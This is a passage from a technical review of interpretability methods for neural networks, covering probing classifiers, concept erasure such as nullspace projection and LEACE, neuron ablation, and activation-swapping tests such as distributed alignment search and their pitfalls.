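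The probe for tense was 82.8% accurate on a recurrent network trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% accurate on one given ordinary training. Across four architectures and three properties, probe accuracy never differed by more than 2.7 points between the two kinds of training. The probe was a small MLP, so these scores do not show how accurate a linear probe would have been.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that all these networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still above the 50% expected by chance and almost the same for both kinds of training.

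This design relied on an automatic parser to sort the sentences, and the parser's tense labels matched the reference labels only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. An artificial task avoids this problem. The networks read two strings of the letters "a" and "b" and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance.

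Networks with smaller internal vectors solved the task equally well but retained less information about the irrelevant "c". This suggests that the larger networks kept that information because they had room for it. Training rewarded them for using the first letter and did not penalise them for preserving the rest.

### XORs of arbitrary features

Language models sometimes make information decodable that has no obvious use and doesn't come directly from the input. The *exclusive or* (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. If a network represents two features along separate directions, their four combinations form the corners of a rectangle. XOR is true at two opposite corners and false at the other two, so no straight line can separate the true cases from the false ones. A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, or 75%. A linear probe can exceed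 75% only if the activations also contain some nonlinear combination of the two features.

The online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes an attempt to refute a suggestion by the researcher Rohin Shah that language models make XORs of arbitrary features decodable even without an obvious reason. The test sentences were statements such as "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." One feature was whether the statement began with "Alice" rather than "Bob", and the other was whether it contained "not". A model has no evident need to know whether exactly one of these is true. But linear probes on a middle layer of Llama-2-13B decoded the XOR almost perfectly, as they did for every other pair of features tested.

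The author then shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still decode both original features, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. The XOR thus passed the random-network test, although it seemed to serve no purpose.

Commenters disputed how general the result was. One used another model, with product sentiment as the second feature, and got no higher than 75%. Another found that the smallest Pythia model exceeded 75% only at its last layer.

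They also questioned the comparison with shuffled weights. A random network lacks the general-purpose representations of a trained one, so failing to decode XORs from it does not show that the trained model learned to compute XORs specifically. In one commenter's simulation, random networks did make XORs decodable, but only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Shah pointed out that combining features with "not" may be useful, since "not" reverses the meaning of a statement.

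Another explanation is that the XOR is a by-product. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$a\oplus b=a+b-2\,(a\wedge b),$$

where $a\wedge b$ is 1 only if both are 1. A network that represents "both are true" along its own direction therefore makes the XOR decodable as well, even if no later layer ever computes it. Many other nonlinear combinations would have the same effect.

The number of XORs a network can make decodable is also limited. A proof in the discussion shows that decoding the XOR of every subset of $n$ independent features takes at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. For 25 features, that is about 5,800 dimensions, more than the 5,120 in Llama-2-13B's residual stream. A model could still make the XORs of many pairs decodable.

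These extra features may also make probes less reliable on new data. Suppose we train a probe for $a$ on examples in which $b$ is always false. Then $a$ and $a\oplus b$ have the same value in every example, and the probe may rely on both. When $b$ is true, they have opposite values. In the post's experiments, a probe for whether a statement was true transferred well from "Alice" to "Bob", but less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. The activations varied much less along the XOR directions than along the basic feature directions, which may be why probes often generalise reasonably well despite the XORs.

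### Learned structure and its use

A probe that is selective, needs only a short code and scores clearly higher than probes on random networks has found structure that training produced. Passing these tests is much better evidence than a high score alone, and it makes comparisons between layers or models more trustworthy. But researchers calculate selectivity, description length, reverse predictivity and the random-network p-value only from activations and labels, so none can show that later layers use the structure.

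Quirke and colleagues studied a neuron that learned to detect German well before the model came to rely on it. A random-network baseline could have confirmed this learning, but only their ablation could show how little the model relied on the neuron at that stage.

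## Experiments that remove the decoded information

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by deleting the information a probe found, letting the network finish its computation and checking how the output changes. If word prediction gets worse without part-of-speech information, the network presumably relied on it. This inference assumes that the deletion removes the whole property and nothing else, which no existing method fully achieves.

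### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a deletion method to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. We begin by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute. We then remove from every activation $x$ its component along the classifier's weight vector $w$:

$$Px = x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

Since $w\cdot Px=0$, the classifier gives the same answer for every input. The vectors for which $w \cdot x = 0$ form the classifier's *nullspace*, which gives the method its name. A new classifier can often still predict the attribute from another direction, so we train one on the projected activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. If the attribute has many classes, each round can remove one direction per class.

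Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removal on a set of static word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling "male" words from "female" ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. However, the number of rounds is a poor measure of the number of directions.

The earlier two-neuron example, with activations $s+d$ (signal plus noise) and $d$ (noise alone), shows why. Removing the direction of the best probe, $(1,-1)$, replaces both activations with their average, $s/2+d$. Neuron 2 now contains some of the signal, which a second probe can decode. The second round removes the only direction left, so $d$ disappears along with $s$.

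If one neuron had contained only $s$ and the other only $d$, a single round would have been enough. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this construction in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* to prove that the number of rounds can change even when the information stays the same. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction, the mean difference, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and distorted the word vectors less.

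### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used nullspace projection to test what BERT relies on. They erased one of six linguistic properties from the last layer's word vectors, then had BERT's output layer predict each word. In the main experiment, the word itself was visible in the input, so accuracy was 94% before erasure.

Any large change to the activations can harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table compares the two kinds of removal.

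| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed (of 768) | Words correct after erasure (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of syntactic link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
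| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy was hardly correlated with the damage (the rank correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value, p = 0.871). This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The damage was also greater whenever more directions were removed, and the number removed ranged from 22 to 738. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance because the deletions differ so much in size.

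The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing. Probes detected these boundaries far more accurately than guessing would (59%), yet erasing the boundary information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used this information.

In another control, they gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for five properties but only to 73.8% for syntactic links, so erasing the information about those links had also destroyed other information.

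When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased coarse part of speech, BERT's accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 84%. We would expect this pattern if BERT used part of speech to decide when a function word should come next.

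### Erasing with the smallest change

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a property in one step. It is based on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. For the usual convex loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average, the classifier gives the same output for each class at that point, so always guessing that output does at least as well.

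Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For a single yes-or-no label, we can write it using the filter and the activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues:

$$r(x)=x-a\,(\hat s-\bar s).$$

Here $\hat s=w\cdot x$ is the output of the least-squares probe, $\bar s$ is its average, and $a$ is the activation pattern. LEACE uses the filter $w$ to estimate how much of the signal an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern $a$. The table shows the result for the two neurons, with the averages set to zero.

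| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | $s+d$ | $d$ |
| Nullspace projection, one round | $s/2+d$ | $s/2+d$ |
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | 0 | 0 |
| Removing the mean difference | 0 | $d$ |
| LEACE | $d$ | $d$ |

Only LEACE removes the signal and leaves the rest of both activations intact.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. Nullspace projection failed the random-direction control for syntactic links and fine part of speech, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. With LEACE, word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.8% for syntactic links, 71.0% for fine part of speech and 90.2% for coarse part of speech. Removing the same number of random directions never lowered it below 93.7%. So BERT's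 output layer seems to use these properties, but the loss for syntactic links was about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original study.

The random-direction control is easy to pass when the method removes so few directions. A few dozen random directions out of 768 contain little information that BERT uses, so removing almost any useful direction would do more damage, whether or not it represented the intended property.

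Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer. *LEACE* calls this *concept scrubbing* and tests it by erasing part-of-speech information throughout several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method with the same guarantee against linear classifiers raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their overall frequency (2.90). The increase in loss therefore depends heavily on what the method deletes besides part of speech.

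### Ablating and shifting neurons

Researchers have also used probe weights to rank individual neurons by importance. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested three rankings of the 768 entries in multilingual BERT's word vectors, which they call neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second used a probe that assumes each entry follows a bell curve, and added the most helpful entry at each step. The third used no probe and ranked entries by how much their means differ between classes.

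Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by training the kind of probe that produced it on the top-ranked neurons and measuring the accuracy, which depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov combined each ranking with both probes, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of these, one probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. The bell-curve probe was often more accurate, but it was also better at memorising random labels.

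They then tested whether BERT uses the top-ranked entries. Setting entries to zero revealed little, because in most cases they could zero about 400 entries in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. Shifting the entries had a much larger effect. To change a word's gender in Spanish, for example, they shifted its top entries by a multiple of the mean difference between masculine and feminine words. Shifting 50 entries in layer 2 changed 49% of the predictions to a wrong word, and in 37% of all cases BERT produced the right word in the wrong gender. When they zeroed 50 entries from the same ranking instead, these figures were 1% and 0%.

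The mean-difference ranking was usually worse for probing but better at finding entries that changed the output when shifted. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. I would put less weight on the comparison between rankings, because the intervention shifts each entry in proportion to its mean difference. This favours the mean-difference ranking, whose top entries are the ones shifted furthest.

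Studies of image networks have found a similarly loose connection between a unit's selectivity and its importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit selective for beds hardly changed overall accuracy. The loss is larger for the worst-affected class, but the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that the correlation between a unit's selectivity and that class's loss of accuracy was still only about 0.22 in magnitude.

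In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed groups of units from four image networks. For each class of image, they sorted the units in a layer into 16 groups by selectivity (how much more active a unit is on that class than on others) and overall activity. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set that group's units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

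Probes decoded the class well both from units that preferred it and from units that preferred other classes. But ablating the units that preferred other classes had no effect on recognising the class, and among the units that preferred it, mainly the most active groups mattered. In AlexNet, one of the four networks, removing the most selective and active group from one layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. For junco birds, the fall did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

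This is good evidence that probe accuracy doesn't identify the units whose removal does most harm. However, zeroing a unit that is already almost inactive on pictures of bookcases changes almost nothing, even if its inactivity helps the network recognise them. A fairer test would also activate such units and check whether the network stops recognising bookcases.

### Deleting a correlated concept

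A method meant to remove one concept can also delete another that the network uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even under very favourable conditions, where some entries of the activation depend only on the target concept and predict it perfectly, while others depend only on the network's main task. A probe trained to maximise the margin between the concept's classes will still give weight to the task entries if they help separate the examples closest to the boundary. Projecting out the probe direction then mixes the two kinds of entries, and further rounds of projection can delete the task information entirely.

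To test this on real text, they trained classifiers to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They then tried to remove negation, which is more common in contradictions. Each classifier was trained on examples that either all contained negation or all lacked it, so it had no reason to use negation, and removing it should not have reduced accuracy. After nullspace projection, accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. It did not fall that far when they were uncorrelated, so the number of projection rounds alone cannot explain the collapse.

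A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that these classifiers had relied on negation. The random-direction control does little to prevent this error, because random directions probably contain less task information than the ones the probe found. LEACE doesn't solve the problem either. If two concepts are correlated, the class averages for one also differ along directions that represent the other, and LEACE removes that difference too.

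LEACE can also delete too little. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee applies to the data as a whole, not within each class of the main task. For example, a person's gender may be undetectable when all professions are pooled but still detectable among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted this possibility.

### Information that comes back

Linear erasure can leave information about a property encoded nonlinearly. After the 35 rounds of erasure that reduced a linear classifier to chance, a small MLP still identified the gender of words with 85% accuracy. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to recover information that a linear probe cannot detect.

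Elazar and colleagues observed such a recovery in BERT. When they erased coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 points. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a faster recovery. Erasing a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent with LEACE lowered a probe's $R^2$ from 0.903 to zero, but after the next attention module the measure was almost as decodable as before.

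Concept scrubbing prevents linear information about a property from returning, but not nonlinear information. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can remove all nonlinear information without damaging the rest, since a network could in principle store a property as if it were encrypted. Partial removal is possible in some cases. After erasure with the method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear classifier identified gender from short biographies only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than guessing, while accuracy on profession stayed between 73% and 75%. Another kind of classifier might still identify gender more accurately.

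Even completely erasing information in one place may not change the output if the network has another copy. Barez and colleagues warn that redundant representations or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour, as may have happened with the French neuron in the largest Pythia model.

### Activations without a matching input

The English noun "boy" has a singular form and a plural form, "boys", but no form without grammatical number. If an experiment erases number from an activation, the result therefore doesn't correspond to any real sentence, and the network may react to it unpredictably.

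*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares erasure with *counterfactual* methods, which replace singular with plural or the reverse. It tests both on BERT's predictions of verbs in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". Separate probes measure *completeness*, how fully the intervention changes the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and *selectivity*, how little it changes that of the other noun ("keys"). This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which measures memorisation. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either is low.

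The table shows the best results for BERT's last layer. RLACE is another linear erasure method. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as nullspace projection but pushes the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries. FGSM uses the gradient of a nonlinear probe.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
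| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method was reliable at every layer. AlterRep did best in the last three layers, the nonlinear methods did best in the first nine, and the erasure methods did worst in nearly every layer.

The low completeness scores for erasure do not prove that the information was still there. A perfect score requires the measuring probe to assign equal probabilities to singular and plural. Canby and colleagues trained that probe only on normal activations, so it may be unreliable on erased ones, as they acknowledge. They also did not test LEACE.

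Later work has partly adapted to these problems. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to its medical data, because a symptom can be absent in a way that a person's gender or occupation cannot. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures completeness and selectivity on Llama-3-8B and the smallest Pythia model, and compares its new method only with counterfactual methods.

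### Interpreting the results

If erasing a property does more harm than removing random directions, the network depends on something in the deleted directions. Showing that it depends on the property itself takes more evidence, such as errors of the kind that losing the property should cause. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies a fairly strict version of the test to models of brain recordings. It requires the damage to be statistically significant and greater than that from removing a random subspace, and also reports controls with shuffled labels and noise. But a property could pass all of these tests only because it is correlated with a concept the network uses. Data in which the property varies independently of other likely concepts would be a better safeguard.

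A null result shows that the network can do the tested task without the linearly readable information at that location. It is stronger evidence that the network does not use the property at all if the erasure covers every layer, nonlinear probes also fail afterwards, and the task includes cases where the property should matter. Average word accuracy, for example, is a poor test of a property that affects only a few words. Even if all three conditions hold, the network may have used the property before the point of erasure, or switched to a backup that it does not normally need.

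## Experiments that swap activations between inputs

Erasing a property can leave an activation that no real input would produce. Activation patching partly avoids this problem because it copies the activation from a run on a real input. An *interchange intervention* uses patching to test whether a chosen part of the network holds a particular variable. If that part does hold the variable, researchers can predict exactly what the network will output after the swap.

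### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that outputs the sum of three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x+y$, stores this partial sum at some location $L$, and then adds $z$.

To test this, we choose a *base* input, say (1, 2, 3), and a *source* input, say (4, 5, 6). We run the network on the source and record the activation at $L$. Then we run it on the base, but replace the activation at $L$ with the recorded one. If $L$ holds the partial sum, the output should be

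$$(4+5)+3=12$$

instead of the usual 6. If $L$ plays no role, the output will stay at 6, and if $L$ holds the complete sum, it will be 15.

We repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction. Some pairs can't distinguish our hypothesis from the hypothesis that $L$ is irrelevant. For example, with (2, 1, 6) as the source, the partial sum is 3 in both runs, so both hypotheses predict an output of 6. In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs for which the swap should change the answer.

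They also constructed an adding network that misleads a probe. It has three hidden neurons:

$$n_1=x+y,\qquad n_2=x+y+z,\qquad n_3=z,\qquad \text{output}=n_2.$$

A linear probe can read the partial sum from $n_1$ perfectly. But swapping $n_1$ leaves the output at 6, because nothing later in the network depends on it, and swapping $n_2$ gives 15. No swap of a single neuron gives the predicted 12, so the network does not add the numbers in the hypothesised order.

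### Causal abstraction

The adding hypothesis is a small algorithm with one intermediate variable. To compare an algorithm with a network, we need an *alignment*, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own set of neurons. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if intervening on the neurons always has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the variables. The network can have far more connections than the algorithm, as long as the effects match.

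Geiger and colleagues applied this idea to a BERT model trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". On a difficult test set, BERT was 88% accurate and a recurrent network was 46% accurate. They hypothesized that BERT first compares matching phrases, such as the two objects, and then uses the relation between them to reach its answer.

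For each type of phrase and each candidate location, the researchers swapped activations between all pairs of 1,000 examples, about a million swaps. They looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted output. For almost every type of phrase, they found a location in BERT where this set was substantial. The sets were much smaller in the recurrent network. No set covered all the examples, so the algorithm only partly describes BERT's computation.

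They also trained linear probes at the same locations. For the relation between the objects, the probes succeeded almost everywhere, whether measured by accuracy or selectivity. The swaps succeeded in only a few places, most clearly in the fourth layer at the position of an adjective. This is good evidence that probes find information in many places where it does not have the hypothesised causal role, but weaker evidence that BERT does not use it there, because redundant copies could hide the effect of a swap.

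### Learning which direction to swap

Swapping whole neurons works only if the network keeps each variable in its own neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show how this assumption can fail, using a network that computes whether two inputs $p$ and $q$ are both true. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, its two hidden neurons are

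$$h_1=0.94p-0.34q,\qquad h_2=0.34p+0.94q,$$

and the network answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8.

If $h_1$ held $p$, copying its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) would make $p$ true and change the answer to "true". But $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the answer remains "false". The hidden neurons are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the first coordinate is exactly $p$, and swapping that coordinate always gives the right answer.

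*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns a suitable rotation. It rotates the base and source activations with a matrix $R$, replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back and lets the network finish. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the outputs agree with the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. When $k=1$, DAS learns a single direction $v$ of length 1, and the swapped activation is

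$$h^*=h_{\text{base}}+(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

In DAS, the researcher has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions $k$, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns $k$. Like a linear probe, DAS finds a direction by training on labels, but its labels are the outputs the network should produce after an intervention.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with this algorithm that was 100% accurate. The best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%, and guessing would give about 50%. The reported accuracies are the best of three runs, measured on the training data, so they are somewhat inflated. But DAS could not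 fit every hypothesis. When the researchers assumed that the intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed close to 50%.

A second experiment shows that a perfect score does not prove that a network has computed the variable in question. A BERT model had to judge pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. Another rotation, trained to look for structure inside this subspace, split it into the identities of the two words with up to 98% accuracy. So BERT seems to have stored both words there without yet working out the relation between them. The same test failed on the matching network, which suggests that this network had computed whether the objects were equal.

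### Editing a syntax tree

Testing the structural probe requires a different intervention, since a syntax tree is not a single value that one can easily swap. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used the probe to create *counterfactual embeddings*. They kept the probe fixed and used gradient descent to change the activations for an ambiguous sentence until the probe decoded a different tree. Then they passed the edited activations to the remaining layers.

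For example, suppose a model has to fill in the next word after "The man saw the girl and the dog". "Yesterday" would fit if the man saw both, but "was" would be better if the dog is the subject of a new clause. A model that uses the syntax tree should change its preference when the tree changes. Tucker and colleagues found evidence that some BERT-based models use a representation of syntax resembling tree distance.

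The model may still use syntax even when such an edit has no effect. Suppose two neurons hold the same syntactic information, the probe gives all its weight to the first, and later layers use only the second. Gradient descent will change only the first neuron, so the probe's predicted tree will change but the model's behaviour will stay the same.

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) showed that language models encode syntax redundantly. They trained probes with *dropout*, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs to zero during training. If two neurons encode the same information, a probe that relied on only one would fail whenever dropout removed it, so the probe learns to use both, and an edit based on the probe then changes both. With these probes, they found that syntax affected the output of models in which earlier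 probes had shown no effect. They could also improve performance by adding syntactic information to the activations.

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) extended these tests to models that read from left to right. These models predict each word before the sentence is complete, so the probes decoded the state of a parser partway through building the tree. When the beginning of a sentence was ambiguous, the decoded states predicted which continuation the model preferred, and editing the activations towards another state changed the model's behaviour.

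These experiments largely answer the question Hewitt and Manning left open, at least for the constructions tested. They are evidence that something closely related to the decoded trees affects the model's behavior. However, gradient descent can change activations along any direction that changes the probe's output, including directions for properties that merely correlate with syntax. The evidence is strongest when the model's preferences change in the specific way the new tree implies.

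### A dormant pathway

Swapping a subspace combines part of one activation with the rest of another, which may create a vector the network never normally produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can make a direction look important when the network does not use it.

A swap along a direction can change the output as predicted only if the direction distinguishes the two inputs and also influences the output. These two properties may come from unrelated sources. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three neurons:

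$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3.$$

The first neuron holds $x$ but is disconnected from the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

Now we swap along an equal mixture of the first two neurons, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, with $x=1$ as the base and $x=5$ as the source. The difference between the two activations along $v$ is $4/\sqrt2$, so the swap adds $(2,2,0)$ to the base. The activation changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$. Swapping the third neuron would have given the same output. The output changes here because the first neuron differs between the inputs, and the swap moves part of that difference into the second neuron, which affects the output.

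MLP modules have many dimensions that could contribute to this effect. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no influence on the output. Many of them may still vary with the input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a well-studied task. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave some milk to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". According to earlier work, attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but did not seem to contribute significantly.

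The researchers trained DAS to find the name-position signal in that MLP and in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead over the other name, in log-odds, and how often it made the model give the other name. A reduction of more than 100% means the other name was ahead on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in lead | Answers changed |
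|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it connected to the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the lead, but swapping all the MLP's neurons, which includes that direction, slightly increased the lead. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when its disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the swap created a pathway the model does not normally use. Based on further tests of how the direction in the residual stream works, they consider it a genuine representation of name position.

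Small changes to an MLP's weights can make a language model output a new fact even when other tests suggest that this MLP did not store the old one. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits are roughly equivalent to swapping activations along one direction, so they too could work through a dormant pathway, which would explain the mismatch.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations vary in many dimensions, including some that later layers ignore. A genuine feature will therefore usually have a part in these disconnected dimensions, so a swap is not necessarily spurious just because it has less effect when this part is removed.

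Their example is the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction also has a disconnected part:

$$(0,0,1)=\underbrace{(0,-0.4,0.8)}_{\text{disconnected}}+\underbrace{(0,0.4,0.2)}_{\text{connected}}.$$

With the same base and source as before, Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This test would therefore classify the one neuron that matters as an illusion.

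This calculation is not convincing, because it uses a connected vector whose length is only 0.45. Rescaling that vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, makes the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output the full 5. The connected part of the misleading direction points the same way, so it also gives 5. Because this network has only one output, the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones. The general point about disconnected dimensions still holds, so the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% in GPT-2 is not decisive by itself. The failure of the whole-MLP swap is stronger evidence against the learned direction.

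Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that changes 4.2% of answers shows a failed search rather than a misleading success. Log-odds can exaggerate small effects. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves that name's lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, and that three with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

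In their reply, Wu and colleagues also looked for the name-position signal in the layer-8 attention module. Swapping activations along a direction in the module's combined output changed the answer as predicted about 48% of the time. Doing the same in any single head never worked, even in the two heads that earlier work had identified as responsible, and using those two together worked less than 20% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads need to act together.

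But this does not show that the heads interact. Each swap could independently remove a small part of the lead, too little to change the answer alone but enough when all the heads are swapped together.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS considers only rotations, but a network might represent a variable nonlinearly. One could therefore replace the rotation with a more flexible *alignment map*, which can be any reversible function from activations to new coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, almost any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that solves it.

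The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. An activation then identifies its input, as in the argument by Pimentel and colleagues about the information in BERT's vectors. A sufficiently complex map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and select an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The map, rather than the network, would then carry out the algorithm's steps.

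Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent can learn such maps in practice. They used Pythia models and the task with two names. A nonlinear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map had almost perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

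Over-powerful probes have this same problem. Hewitt and Liang showed that a large MLP probe can memorise random labels, and here the alignment map can supply a computation that the network lacks. Some of the same remedies help. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, accuracy was low. But they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and they note that research on probes never settled the equivalent question.

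Keeping the map linear is a reasonable default. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. This may be partly because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

### Parasite features

Even linear maps can produce misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent language model should follow. Under this rule, the subject's gender determines the verb's number, as in "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter are". They then trained alignment maps on Pythia-1B that were only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS, adding a linear transformation of two coordinates.

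The swaps worked. The map had connected a direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects with an unrelated direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The researchers call this combination a *parasite feature*. The network may normally use both directions for other purposes, unlike the disconnected and dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Rotations alone had weaker effects in this experiment, but they can provably also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

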